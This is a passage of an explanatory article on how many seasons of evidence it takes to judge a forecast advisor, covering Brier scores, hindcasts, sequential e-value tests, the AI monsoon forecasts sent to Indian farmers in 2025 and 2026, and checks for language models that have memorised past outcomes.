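A calibrated advisor who says 90% or 10% gains 0.24 when right and loses 0.56 when wrong, so the average gain is 0.16 and the standard deviation is 0.24. The same formula gives (2.487 × 0.24 ÷ 0.16)² ≈ 14 years.

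That second answer is too low. The formula assumes that the average gain is normally distributed, which is a rough approximation when one or two misses decide the result. This advisor's score depends only on how many years they get right, so the power can be calculated exactly. They beat climatology if they are right more than 70% of the time, which is halfway between 50% and 90%. To rule out a hit rate of 70% or less after 14 years, they need 13 hits, and an advisor whose true hit rate is 90% manages that only 58% of the time. The power doesn't pass 80% until 28 years of forecasts. A similar correction raises the 130 years only to about 140.

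### Knowing something and beating the baseline

An easier test ignores the stated probabilities and asks whether the advisor picks the right outcome more often than a coin would. For a hit rate of 70% against 50%, the calculation is

N = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × 0.458) ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 37

where 0.5 and 0.458 are the standard deviations of a single yes-or-no result at hit rates of 50% and 70%. The advisor passes with 24 or more hits in 37 years.

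The two tests differ so much because an advisor who says 70% or 30% has to be right in more than 60% of years to beat climatology on the Brier score, but in only more than 50% to beat a coin. The true hit rate of 70% is 20 points above the coin's rate but only 10 points above the Brier break-even rate, and halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of years needed.

| Calibrated advisor says | Average gain per year | Standard deviation | Years to show they beat climatology | Years to show they know something |
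|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or 40% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 594 | 153 |
| 70% or 30% | 0.04 | 0.18 | 130 | 37 |
| 80% or 20% | 0.09 | 0.24 | 44 | 15 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 14 (exact: 28) | 8 |

A farmer needs the harder test before taking the stated probabilities at face value. The easier test is enough to start with if the farmer is willing to correct the probabilities, but working out the correction also takes data. For example, after 37 years with a hit rate of 70%, the 95% range for the true rate is still about 55% to 85%.

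The table is optimistic in assuming that the advisor favors one outcome every year, since many would sometimes be too unsure to do so. A calibrated advisor who says 50% in half of the years and 70% or 30% in the rest needs about 266 years to beat climatology, because the 50% forecasts gain nothing over it.

Rare events take longer still. Suppose drought comes one year in ten, and an advisor can rule it out in half of all years and gives it a 20% chance in the others. Those forecasts would be very useful to a farmer, yet the formula gives about 200 years to show that the advisor beats climatology. Showing that the advisor knows something would take less time, but still about 50 years. Five droughts would be expected in that time, and if all five came in years when the advisor had given a 20% chance, the probability of that happening by luck would be 1 in 32.

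### Forecasts of a quantity

Some advisors forecast an amount, such as the season's rainfall in millimetres. Evaluators often judge these forecasts by their correlation with the outcomes, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the two rise and fall together. Correlations from small samples have a lopsided distribution, which makes them awkward to test directly. Fisher's transformation largely fixes this by converting a correlation r to

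z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

which is approximately normal with a standard deviation of 1/√(N − 3). For the same 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the number of years is

N = (2.487 ÷ z)² + 3

A verdict needs about 24 years of forecasts if the true correlation is 0.5 (z = 0.549), and about 68 years if it is 0.3 (z = 0.310).

These numbers apply to the easier question of whether the forecaster knows anything. Siegert and colleagues show that the squared correlation is the skill, measured by mean squared error, that the forecasts would have after the best straight-line correction for bias and exaggeration. So a correlation of 0.5 means a potential skill of 25%, and 0.3 means 9%. An advisor could have a correlation of 0.5 and still overstate seasonal rainfall by 200 mm on average. The yes-or-no advisor with a hit rate of 70% has a correlation of 0.4 with the outcomes. Fisher's formula gives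 38 years for that correlation, almost the same as the 37 from counting hits.

### Hindcasts and the trouble with 20 years

No AI model is likely to stay in service for 37 years. Weather services have the same problem because they replace their models every few years. They therefore test each new model on hindcasts, which are forecasts for past seasons made with only the information available before each season. Even hindcasts often cover only about 20 years, because running a climate model for many past seasons takes a lot of computing and older observations are limited.

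Siegert and colleagues tested whether a climate model predicts summer temperatures better when it starts from each year's actual soil and snow conditions instead of their long-term average. They used hindcasts for the 17 summers from 1993 to 2009. In central Europe, the correlation with observed temperatures rose from 0.56 to 0.80, but a standard test gave a p-value of 0.11, meaning that luck alone would produce a gap at least this large 11% of the time.

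The standard test assumes that the two sets of forecasts are independent, but both came from the same model and had a correlation of 0.62 with each other. A test that allows for this gave a p-value of 0.06, still above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement ran from −0.05 to 0.65. Even if the true correlations were 0.56 and 0.80, this second test would have had only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement with 17 summers, and the standard test a 30% chance.

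Northeastern Brazil was an exception. The correlation there rose from 0.41 to 0.83, and ten years would have been enough to detect that improvement with 80% power. The other three regions in the study needed more than 40 years. Siegert and colleagues recommend extending hindcasts to about 40 years, but they estimate that a harder problem, detecting a rise in correlation from 0.1 to 0.4 in forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, would take 120 winters. The oscillation is a see-saw in air pressure between Iceland and the Azores that affects how mild and wet European winters are.

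Hindcasts of the same oscillation show how misleading a 20-year record can be. *Impact of hindcast length on estimates of seasonal climate predictability* (Shi, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) compared eight models' hindcasts with what happened in 42 winters. The table shows the correlations for three of the models. The first two rows are based on pressure patterns about 5 km up, and the third on pressure at sea level.

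| Model from | 1960–1979 | 1980–2001 | All 42 winters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Météo-France | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts | −0.42 | 0.45 | −0.12 |
| Kiel | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.26 |

Someone who saw only the later period would have rated the European Centre's model highly and dismissed Kiel's, while someone who saw only the earlier period would have done the opposite. Shi and colleagues conclude that 20 hindcasts are too few to assess seasonal skill.

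Luck could explain much of this. If a model's true correlation is 0.1, an estimate from 20 winters will fall between about −0.36 and 0.52 in 95% of cases. But some of the variation may be real. Weisheimer, Decremer and colleagues (2019), in *How confident are predictability estimates of the winter North Atlantic Oscillation?*, ran one model over the 110 winters from 1900 to 2009 and found that its skill changed drastically in the middle of the century. They attribute such changes to slow variations in the climate. Adding older years to a test reduces the role of luck, but the seasons in some of those years may have been easier or harder to predict than they are now. Forty years seems a sensible target for an advisor's hindcasts, as long as the evaluator also compares the two halves and doesn't read too much into a modest difference.

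### Comparing advisors on the same seasons

A farmer choosing between two advisors should score them on the same seasons. A freak year then usually lowers both scores, and most of its effect disappears when the farmer subtracts one from the other.

The saving depends on how strongly the two advisors' scores rise and fall together. If each advisor's yearly scores have variance σ² and the correlation between the two sets of scores is ρ, then over N seasons

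Variance of the average difference, separate seasons = 2σ²/N

Variance of the average difference, shared seasons = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N

With ρ = 0.8, a comparison over shared seasons requires only a fifth as many years for the same precision. To get this benefit, the evaluator has to analyze the yearly differences instead of comparing two separate averages.

Siegert and colleagues' results for West Africa show how much the choice of test can matter. Starting from actual soil conditions raised the correlation only from 0.69 to 0.75, but the two sets of forecasts were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.98. The standard test gave a p-value of 0.37 and the paired test gave 0.03. Siegert and colleagues warn against confusing statistical significance with practical importance, and a farmer would probably never notice the difference between forecasts this similar.

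Developers of AI weather models now use paired tests routinely. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) compares rival systems over the same 26 weeks of one autumn and winter. The comparison is fair for those months, but another year might favour a different system. The monsoon has only one onset a year, and *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* concludes that small samples are one reason nobody can rank the models definitively.

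### Why fifty districts aren't fifty years

An evaluator who can't wait many years could check forecasts for more places. An AI advisor that forecasts the rains for 50 districts produces 50 results each season, so 130 results would take less than three years. But the districts share much of their weather, so an advisor that is right about one will usually be right about its neighbours.

Suppose the advisor's yearly gains over climatology in any two districts have a correlation of ρ. Then n districts provide as much information about the average gain as

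n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 50 districts and ρ = 0.5, that is about 2. The 130 years become about 66, and adding another thousand districts would hardly help, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ. If the districts lie far enough apart that ρ is only 0.1, the 50 are worth about 8.5 and the test takes some 15 years. Ten districts in different climates can therefore be better evidence than a hundred in one state.

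Maps of forecast skill are easy to misread for the same reason. Siegert and colleagues tested for an improvement at 6,964 points on land and found a significant one at 443 of them, or 6.4%. Luck alone should produce about 5%. If the points were independent, the chance of finding so many by luck would be about 2 in 10 million. But nearby points have similar weather, and Siegert and colleagues estimated that the map held only about 90 independent regions, so 6.4% could easily be luck.

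Forecasts close together in time also overlap. Shi and colleagues describe a test of forecasts for four-year averages, with a new forecast starting each year. It had 46 forecasts, but they were worth only about ten independent ones. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025), which introduces an AI model for long-range weather forecasts, corrects for this when comparing models. If r is the correlation between one score difference and the next, N forecasts count as

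N × (1 − r) ÷ (1 + r)

With r = 0.5, 90 forecasts count as only 30 independent ones. Repeated questions are an extreme case. Someone who asks a chatbot about this year's monsoon a hundred times learns how consistent its answers are, but still has only one season to check them against.

### Checking every year without fooling oneself

Few evaluators will wait 37 years before looking at the results. Most will check after every season and be tempted to stop when the record looks convincing, which makes the usual tests more likely to find skill where there is none. Suppose an advisor knows nothing and is right half the time. If the evaluator tests the number of hits every year at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm within 20 years is about 10%, compared with 2% for a single test in year 20. If the yearly tests continue indefinitely, a false alarm is certain eventually.

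Testing before all the forecasts are in can raise the risk of a false alarm, even with hundreds of forecasts. Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated 600 forecasts from each of two equally good forecasters. Testing early, after 150, 300 and 450 forecasts, raised the false-alarm rate of a standard 5% test to 12%.

Their alternative works like a series of bets against the baseline. The evaluator starts with one unit of play money and stakes all of it each season. In the simplest version, the evaluator multiplies the total by the probability the advisor gave to what happened, divided by the baseline probability. If the climatological probability of late rains is 40% and the advisor's is 95%, late rains multiply the total by 0.95 ÷ 0.40 = 2.375. If the rains aren't late, the multiplier is 0.05 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.083, and the evaluator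 loses most of the money.

If climatology is right about the odds, these bets are fair, because the average multiplier is 0.4 × 2.375 + 0.6 × 0.083 = 1. Statisticians call the running total an e-value. By Ville's inequality (1939), if climatology is right, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check the total every year, stop at any time and declare success if it reaches 20, with a false-alarm rate of no more than 5%.

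The next table applies this to the ten seasons of advisors A and B, with climatology's constant 40% as the baseline.

| Season | Rains late? | A's total | B's total | B's total in the Brier test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 1.33 | 1.58 | 1.11 |
| 2 | yes | 2.00 | 3.76 | 1.34 |
| 3 | no | 1.33 | 5.95 | 1.49 |
| 4 | no | 1.78 | 9.43 | 1.66 |
| 5 | yes | 2.67 | 22.39 | 2.00 |
| 6 | no | 1.78 | 1.87 | 1.15 |
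| 7 | yes | 0.89 | 4.43 | 1.39 |
| 8 | no | 1.19 | 7.02 | 1.54 |
| 9 | yes | 1.78 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 10 | no | 2.37 | 1.39 | 1.05 |

B's total passed 20 after five correct and very confident forecasts. An evaluator could have stopped there and concluded that the chance of late rains wasn't 40% every year, and that B knew something about which years would differ. The later collapse doesn't undo that conclusion, because the 5% guarantee covers the first time the total reaches 20.

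The last column tests the harder claim, that B's stated probabilities beat climatology on the Brier score. When B gives 95% and climatology gives 40%, their expected Brier scores are equal if the true chance is 67.5%, the midpoint. The evaluator therefore bets that the chance is higher than 67.5%, and must choose a specific figure before the season. In one case study, Henzi and Ziegel set it three-quarters of the way from the baseline's forecast to the challenger's, which here is about 81%. The total is then multiplied by 0.81 ÷ 0.675 = 1.20 if the rains are late, and by 0.19 ÷ 0.325 = 0.58 if they are not. B's total never rises above 2, so there is almost no evidence that its stated probabilities beat climatology.

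A test that can be stopped at any time has less power. With a baseline of 50%, the calibrated advisor who says 70% or 30% has roughly a 60% chance of reaching an e-value of 20 within 37 years, and needs about 55 years for an 80% chance. The same loss of power appears in Henzi and Ziegel's comparison of two ways of correcting rain forecasts for Brussels airport, which used about 1,700 days of data. For forecasts five days ahead, a standard test gave a p-value of 0.0002, while the e-value was 17, just below the threshold of 20. An evaluator who really will look only once should use the standard test. But when results come in yearly and someone decides each spring whether to keep paying the advisor, the e-value seems worth the extra years.

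### Better on average, or only sometimes

Henzi and Ziegel's test can also mislead because it tests the hypothesis that the baseline is at least as good as the advisor in every season. A large e-value therefore shows only that the advisor was better in some seasons. Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, give the example of a forecaster who is slightly better than a rival every Sunday and much worse on the other six days. A powerful test of this kind would eventually reject the hypothesis that the rival is at least as good every day, although most people would prefer the rival.

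Choe and Ramdas test the average difference in scores instead. Their method gives a range for the average after every forecast, and with 95% probability all of the ranges are correct at once. As with e-values, an evaluator can check the ranges at any time. Choe and Ramdas used the method to compare the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games. The odds were better on average, but this became clear only after about 10,000 games. A farmer sees far too few seasons in a lifetime to distinguish two similar advisors this way.

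An average can also hide changes in calibration. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, point out that a forecaster who is biased one way for six months and the other way for the next six can look well calibrated over the year. They use e-values to test calibration as the forecasts come in. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, applied the method to monthly forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, and found that calibration failed in distinct episodes. Some models were badly overconfident in the United States during the global financial crisis, and in the euro area when inflation surged after the pandemic. Tests on the whole record often missed such episodes.

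The method would be slow to help a farmer, though. Grob and colleagues leave the first ten results out of the bet because they use them to work out what kind of error to look for. Collecting ten results takes less than a year with monthly forecasts, but a decade with yearly ones.

A farmer choosing between advisors A and B treats neither as the default and wants the better of the two. *Sequential Scoring Rule Evaluation for Forecast Method Selection* (Frazier and Poskitt, 2025) adapts a procedure from the 1940s to this problem. The evaluator keeps a running comparison of the two advisors' scores and chooses one as soon as the comparison crosses a boundary in that advisor's favour. Until then, the evaluator waits for another season.

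With the logarithmic score, the comparison is the ratio of A's total to B's in the table. In the original procedure, boundaries of 9 to 1 in either direction keep the chance of choosing the wrong advisor to about 10%, if one advisor's probabilities are exactly right. After season 5 the ratio favoured B by 8.4 to 1, just short of the boundary. By season 10 it favoured A by 1.7 to 1. Frazier and Poskitt extend the procedure to cases where neither advisor is exactly right. The correct boundaries then depend on quantities that nobody knows in advance, so Frazier and Poskitt set the boundaries using a form of e-value. A farmer who can't wait for the ratio to reach a boundary can pick whichever advisor is ahead, but they warn that this can noticeably raise the chance of picking the wrong one.

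## Testing an AI advisor on past seasons

A farmer who wants 40 seasons of evidence about an AI advisor may not have to wait 40 years, because some AI systems can forecast seasons that are already over. A weather model can forecast India's 2009 monsoon as if it were still May 2009, as long as its developers didn't use that year to build it and the evaluator gives it only the data that existed then. An evaluator can't test a human advisor this way, because an agronomist who remembers that year's drought can't forecast as if it hadn't happened. A language model may have the same problem, since its training data may describe how the season ended.

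### Running a hindcast

To run a hindcast, the evaluator freezes one version of the model, chooses past dates for it to forecast from, and supplies only the information that existed on each date. The evaluator then scores the forecasts with the same definitions, baseline and scoring rule used for live forecasts.

The choice of start dates affects which errors a test can detect. Evaluators often start the model a few days before an event that they already know took place. This can reveal when a model fails to foresee the rains, but not when it keeps forecasting rains that don't come, an error that can lead farmers to sow too early and lose their seed. Masiwal and colleagues avoided this problem in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* by starting each model twice a week from early May until the rains arrived.

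Weather services often run hindcasts with a different set-up from the one behind their daily forecasts. Most AI weather models need so little computing that an evaluator can test the exact version farmers will get. Masiwal and colleagues produced hindcasts for every year from 1965 to 2024 with four AI models. A fifth, Google DeepMind's GenCast, needs about 100 times as much computing, so they ran it for only 20 of those 60 years.

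Keeping later information out of the test is difficult. The hindcasts started from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that comes out several days late, while a live forecast has to start from rougher same-day data. Masiwal and colleagues tried both starting points for 20 May 2025 and got broadly similar forecasts. Google's NGCM also needs sea temperatures for the weeks it is forecasting. Masiwal and colleagues used long-term averages for these, because a live forecast would not have had the temperatures observed later.

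### Six unseen monsoons

Most AI weather models were trained on weather from 1979 to about 2018, which leaves roughly six unseen monsoons (2019–2024) for testing. India's rain-gauge records go back to 1901, so Masiwal and colleagues also tested on 1965–1978, although the data used to start the forecasts are poorer for those years because they predate weather satellites.

The number of unseen seasons also differs between models. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts trained its AI model, AIFS, on data up to 2022, so only two of the six recent seasons were outside its training data. Google trained this version of NGCM only on data from 2001–2018, which leaves 42 unseen seasons since 1965.

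Most of the models were useful up to 15 days ahead. In India's core monsoon zone, a belt of largely rain-fed farmland, their forecasts of the monsoon's onset in 2019–2024 were about two days closer to the actual date than the historical average was. At 16–30 days, most were no better than the historical average or slightly worse. Including 1965–1978 made the models look more skilful, mainly because the historical average's error was about a day larger in those years.

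These results don't show which model is best, because the samples are small and Masiwal and colleagues found that no model did best in every region and on every measure. FuXi, a Chinese model, had competitive date errors but in some summers never forecast an onset. A related model, FuXi-S2S, beat the historical average on date errors, false alarms and misses up to 15 days ahead, yet had negative skill on the Brier score. It was tested on only three seasons outside its training data, and it did better over 2004–2021, most of which its developers had used for training. The difference could be due to luck or to that overlap with the training data.

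The University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, which led the evaluation, was less cautious in its publicity, announcing that NGCM and AIFS "consistently outperformed" the other models. The paper gives partly practical reasons for choosing those two. For instance, GenCast took too much computing power to test over many years, and FuXi-S2S couldn't run on live data.

Raw probabilities were overconfident for every model that gave them, not just NGCM. Forecasters get these probabilities by running a weather model many times, 51 in NGCM's case, and counting the share of runs in which the rains begin. Events happened less often than these shares implied. *Operational benchmarking of AI and NWP models for false monsoon onset prediction* (Gupta, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) found the same overconfidence at high probabilities in forecasts of false starts.

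### A baseline that changes while the farmer waits

Masiwal and colleagues compared the models with a fixed climatology, which gives the same forecast of the onset date all season. A farmer standing in a dry field on 26 June has better information than that, because the rains clearly haven't come yet. Aitken and colleagues therefore built a baseline that updates as the season passes:

Chance of onset next week, given none so far = historical chance of onset next week ÷ historical chance of onset after today

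In one area of central India, the fixed climatology gives a 9% chance that the rains will begin in the week after 26 June, while the updated baseline gives 42%. These figures imply that the rains begin after 26 June in about 21% of years, since 9 ÷ 0.42 is about 21.

An advisor could exploit this gap. Suppose that on 26 June it gives a 42% chance, based only on the calendar and the sky. If 42% is the true chance, the advisor's expected Brier score is 0.42 × 0.58 ≈ 0.24. The fixed climatology forecast of 9% has an expected score that is (0.42 − 0.09)² ≈ 0.11 higher, or 0.35. The advisor therefore appears to have a skill of 31%, even though its forecast gave the farmer no new information.

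In tests by Aitken and colleagues, the updated baseline beat the fixed one at every lead time from one to four weeks. It also beat NGCM's raw probabilities, and on some measures it beat NGCM at longer lead times even after the team corrected the model's overconfidence. More than a week ahead, the AI models did not beat the updated baseline on their own. Aitken and colleagues argue that nobody should send farmers a forecast that can't beat this baseline, because some farmers will take the forecast at face value and end up worse informed.

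### Combining the models with the rainfall record

Aitken and colleagues therefore blended the two AI models with the updated baseline. For each area and forecast date, a regression combines the baseline's probabilities for the next four weeks with the heaviest five-day and lightest ten-day rainfall that each model predicts. It then gives the probability that the rains will begin in each of those four weeks or later. The weights depend on the lead time, so a model's rain forecast can count heavily for next week and lightly for the week after. A predicted wet spell also counts for less in early June than in late June, because an early one may well be a false start.

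The regression has about 150 coefficients when written out in full, which is a lot to estimate from 25 seasons, even with 32 areas in each. A formula that flexible can fit chance patterns in the past data. To guard against this, Aitken and colleagues left out one year at a time, fitted the regression to the other 24 and scored its forecasts for the missing year. This differs slightly from a hindcast, because the forecast for 2005 uses weights learned partly from 2006–2024. The difference probably matters little unless the relationship between the models' forecasts and the rains is changing.

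The table shows how the blend improved on the fixed climatology at lead times of up to four weeks. The discrimination score here compares weeks when the rains began with weeks when they didn't.

| Seasons | How the blend met them | Brier score | Ranked probability score | Discrimination score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2024 | Each year left out in turn | 5–10% better | 20–25% better | 3–5 points higher |
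| 1965–1978 | Weights fitted to 2000–2024 | Smaller gains at most lead times | Better | Higher |
| 2025 | Live forecasts | About 20% better | About 20% better | 20 points higher |

The blend also beat the updated baseline in all three periods, though for 1965–1978 only up to three weeks ahead.

Aitken and colleagues point out that the results on past seasons could overstate the system's skill. Both AI models had trained on many of the seasons from 2000 to 2018, and AIFS had trained on all of them. The researchers also chose the two models partly because they had done well on past seasons, and models chosen that way have usually had some luck as well as skill. This selection bias affects even the 1965–1978 results, since those years helped decide which models to use. The researchers expect both biases to be small, because the candidate models had similar skill and didn't do noticeably better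 on their training years. That seems reasonable, but 2025 is the only season that played no part in building the system.

### The forecasts of 2025

This blend produced the monsoon messages that 38 million farmers in 13 states received in 2025. The season was unusual. The monsoon reached the Indian mainland on 24 May, eight days early, and many farmers expected the rains to reach them early too. Five days later it stalled, and much of central India stayed dry until the middle of June. In forecasts started on 20 May, both AI models had predicted the early burst and the long pause.

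The next table shows how the two models did in the core monsoon zone that year, before any blending. A false alarm here is a forecast of onset with no actual onset near the predicted date, and a miss is an onset that the model didn't forecast at all.

| 2025 season | Fixed climatology | AIFS | NGCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, 1–15 days ahead | 6.0 days | 2.3 days | 2.5 days |
| False alarms | 17.5% | 3.8% | 8.2% |
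| Misses | 39% | 18.5% | 17% |
| Average error, 16–30 days ahead | 6.0 days | 6.8 days | 4.9 days |
| False alarms | 28.6% | 34% | 29.9% |
| Misses | 17.6% | 23.9% | 11.8% |

AIFS did worse than the historical average on all three measures at 16–30 days, even though its map of the coming weeks had shown the pause. A model can get the broad pattern right and still be wrong by several days about when the rains will start in a particular place.

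Suppose a good system would predict such a pause 60% of the time, and a worthless one would appear to do so 15% of the time. A correct forecast of the pause then multiplies the odds that the system is good by 60 ÷ 15 = 4, so someone who started at even odds would move to 80%. This update counts only once, even if the forecast was right in 20 areas, because the pause was a single weather event. The two models' forecasts aren't independent evidence either, since both models were trained largely on the same reanalysis.

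The update shrinks further if people chose the pause as the test after seeing the season. Suppose a season has four striking features, and supporters will cite any one that the forecasts got right. The worthless system has a 48% chance of getting at least one right, and the good system has a 97% chance, so a success only doubles the odds that the system is good. Fortunately, Aitken and colleagues scored the whole season with the measures they had used for earlier years.

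The blend was about as accurate in 2025 as in a typical year. Its skill scores rose because climatology, the baseline, was less accurate than usual. The scores also cover at most 21 of the 28 areas that received forecasts, each roughly 200 km across, fewer than the publicity might suggest. Aitken and colleagues left out seven areas where onset, by the agricultural definition, had come before the first message went out, because those areas don't test the model. A farmer in one of them would probably still count a late message as a failure of the service.

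Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh who got the messages, switched to more lucrative crops because of the forecast. He told the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth that it had been accurate and that he would rely on such forecasts in future. His trust is understandable, but he has seen the forecasts tested in only one season.

The 2025 season shows, as hindcasts can't, that the system worked on live data in a year when the usual guess was badly wrong. It adds much less to the estimate of the system's average skill.

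### The forecasts of 2026

On 12 May 2026, the India Meteorological Department launched its own AI system, which gives probabilities for the monsoon's arrival in 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of a district) across 15 states and one union territory. Informist's *IMD to issue granular forecast of southwest monsoon advancement in 15 states* (2026) reports that the forecasts come out every Wednesday and extend up to four weeks ahead. The department defines onset in much the same way as the Chicago team.

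At the launch, the minister for earth sciences said the system had "a model error margin of around four days", according to Rediff's *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (2026). That figure could mean several things. The table assumes the errors follow a normal distribution.

| What "around four days" might mean | Onsets within four days of the forecast | Onsets more than a week off |
|---|---|---|
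| The average error | 58% | 16% |
| One standard deviation | 68% | 8% |
| A 95% range | 95% | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 |

A farmer would also need to know how far ahead the forecasts were made, which seasons they covered, and how large the average error would have been if the historical average date had been used as the forecast in those seasons. An average error of four days would be impressive for forecasts made three weeks ahead but poor for forecasts made three days ahead. The miss rate also matters, because a model can keep its average error low by not forecasting an onset in uncertain cases.

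Nobody seems to have published a verification of the block forecasts by early December 2026, though the season provided a good test. *India's monsoon has hit a pause* (Sangomla, 2026) reported in June that the monsoon had been stalled for a week and that rainfall in central India was 62% below normal. An evaluator with the Wednesday forecasts from late May and early June could check whether they gave low probabilities to the weeks that turned out dry.

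The department's older forecast for Kerala, at India's southern tip, did badly in 2026. It gave 26 May as the onset date, but the India Meteorological Department's *Southwest Monsoon has set in over Kerala, today the 4th June, 2026* (2026) put the actual onset nine days later. The miss isn't evidence against the block forecasts, which come from a different system and don't cover Kerala. Aitken and colleagues note that onset in Kerala has little correlation with onset in the rest of the country.

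### When the advisor has read the answer

Leakage happens when information about the outcome gets into a forecast that is supposed to predate it. This is a modest worry for AI weather models, because developers train them mainly to predict the next few hours or days of global weather rather than the date the rains begin in a district. The models also still have to work forward from the data for 20 May.

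Knowledge of later events can ruin this test for a language model. A chatbot trained in 2026 may have read dozens of articles about the pause in the 2025 monsoon. If an evaluator asks it to imagine that it is 20 May 2025 and forecast the rains in central India, it can answer accurately from those articles even if it has no ability to forecast. Telling it to ignore later events doesn't remove what it learned about them.

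Memorizing even a few past outcomes can inflate a chatbot's score. Suppose the rains are late in half of all years, and a chatbot with no forecasting ability is tested on a 20-season hindcast. It has memorized six of the outcomes and assigns them a probability of 95%, and it assigns 50% for the other fourteen seasons. Its Brier score is (6 × 0.0025 + 14 × 0.25) ÷ 20 = 0.176, against 0.25 for climatology. That is a skill of 30%, higher than the blended monsoon system achieved in any of its test periods, but the chatbot will have no skill in forecasting next year's monsoon.

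Later information can leak into a test of farming advice in less obvious ways. Many advisory chatbots draw on a library of documents. A seed guide published in 2020 reflects trials from the preceding years, so a chatbot that consults it in a hindcast for 2017 has access to that season's results. A web search restricted to old dates can return a page that someone has since updated. The evaluator's questions can also leak the answer, because someone who asks about a false start in a particular year probably chose that year because it had one.

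### Detecting and limiting leakage

A simple check for memorization is to ask the chatbot when the rains began in a given district in each past year. If its answers are closer to the true dates than the historical average is, it has memorized some of the seasons, and the evaluator should discard the hindcast or at least those years. Inaccurate answers are less informative, because the chatbot may not recall a date but still have learned that 2009 was a bad year, which is enough to bias a forecast.

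A more direct test is to swap the dates on the data. The evaluator takes the May weather reports from a year when the rains came early and labels them with the date of a year when they came late. A chatbot that is really forecasting should respond to the reports, so if it forecasts late rains, it is probably relying on the date. Removing dates and place names also helps, although a distinctive set of reports could still reveal the year, and an honest forecaster would use the place name.

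Lead time also helps distinguish forecasting skill from memory. Skill declines as lead time increases, as it did for the monsoon models, which were mostly no better than the historical average beyond two weeks. Memory doesn't decline this way, so a chatbot whose hindcasts of the onset date are as good from January as from June is almost certainly recalling dates from its training data.

Evaluators can also compare the chatbot's skill on seasons before and after the date its training data end. Some seasons are easier to forecast than others, so they need a weather model or another forecaster without the leak as a control. If the chatbot's skill falls from 30% to 5% across that date while the control's falls from 12% to 10%, the later seasons were slightly harder, and leakage probably explains most of the rest of the chatbot's decline. For a recent chatbot, there may have been only one monsoon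 since its training data ended, in which case both later skill figures would be mostly luck.

Tests on past seasons are better when they use outcomes that can't have been in the chatbot's training data, such as a seed company's unpublished trials, a farmer's own yield records or readings from a private rain gauge. The evaluator also has to keep these records out of the chatbot's library. A chatbot trained on reports of a drought can still guess that an unpublished trial from that season yielded poorly, so questions about differences within a season, such as which of two varieties yielded more in the same field, are safer.

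A developer could also train a language model only on text written before the test seasons, but that would be a different and probably weaker model than the one farmers use. The only complete protection is to log forecasts before the season, as the monsoon researchers did in 2025. For most chatbots, a hindcast can therefore reveal faults but can't establish skill. A chatbot that forecasts badly even when it may have seen the answers isn't worth a live trial.

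### A new version every year

A live test avoids leakage but takes time, and the advisor may change before the results are out. Farmers received the blended monsoon forecasts in the summer of 2025, and papers evaluating them came out in 2026. By May 2026, the India Meteorological Department had launched a different system. Changing a chatbot's document library, instructions or translation software can alter its advice as much as changing its language model, so all of these are part of the version being tested.

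Once someone has fixed the questions, the baseline and the outcomes, they can reuse the whole hindcast to test a new weather model before any farmer relies on it. Running the old and new versions on the same seasons also shows quickly whether the update has made the forecasts worse.

The old version's score carries over only in part. Take the calibrated advisor who says 70% or 30% each year, whose gain over climatology has a standard deviation of 0.183 from year to year. After 40 seasons, the average gain has a standard error of 0.029. Suppose that an update typically changes the true average gain by 0.03 in either direction. The uncertainty about the new version is then

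√(0.029² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.042

which is what a record of about 19 seasons would give. Forty seasons with the old version are worth roughly 19 with the new one, and even a limitless record of the old version would be worth no more than 37. Nobody knows the typical size of a change for farm chatbots, so 0.03 is only a guess. If updates often change the advice a lot, the old record is worth very little.

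Corrections for overconfidence transfer poorly from one version of an advisor to the next. A farmer who has learned to read the old version's 95% as 75% may be wrong to do the same with the new one. The blended monsoon system has the same problem. Its builders fitted its weights to hindcasts from particular versions of AIFS and NGCM, and would have to refit them after replacing either model.

Each update can also reduce the number of seasons left for testing. AIFS was trained on data up to 2022, which left two seasons since 1979 that it had not seen. A successor trained on data up to 2024 would have no unseen seasons from 1979 through 2024. Seasons before 1979 can still be used to test weather models, but a language model's training text may cover even those.

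A record is also specific to its subject. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026) announced $60 million to bring AI forecasts of weather and crop disease to 100 million farmers over three years, with the University of Chicago among the recipients. The method may well transfer to other countries. In Indian tests by Aitken and colleagues, the blend lost little skill when its baseline used fewer years of rain-gauge data, which is encouraging for places with short rainfall records. But skill at forecasting the Indian monsoon is weak evidence of skill at forecasting rain in East Africa, and almost no evidence of skill at forecasting a wheat disease.

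### Old seasons in a changing climate

A changing climate makes old seasons a worse guide to the next one. Suppose the rains in a district have been arriving a day later each decade, and typically vary by eight days from year to year. An average of the onset dates from 1901 to 2024 is centred on 1962, so it will be about six days too early for 2025. An average of the last 30 years will be only about a day and a half too early. Its standard error is larger, at 1.5 days instead of 0.7, but it is still a much better baseline. Without a trend, the long average would be better.

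An advisor that has only picked up the trend will look skilful when compared with the long average. The evaluator should therefore also score it against the recent baseline, and be suspicious if most of the skill disappears.

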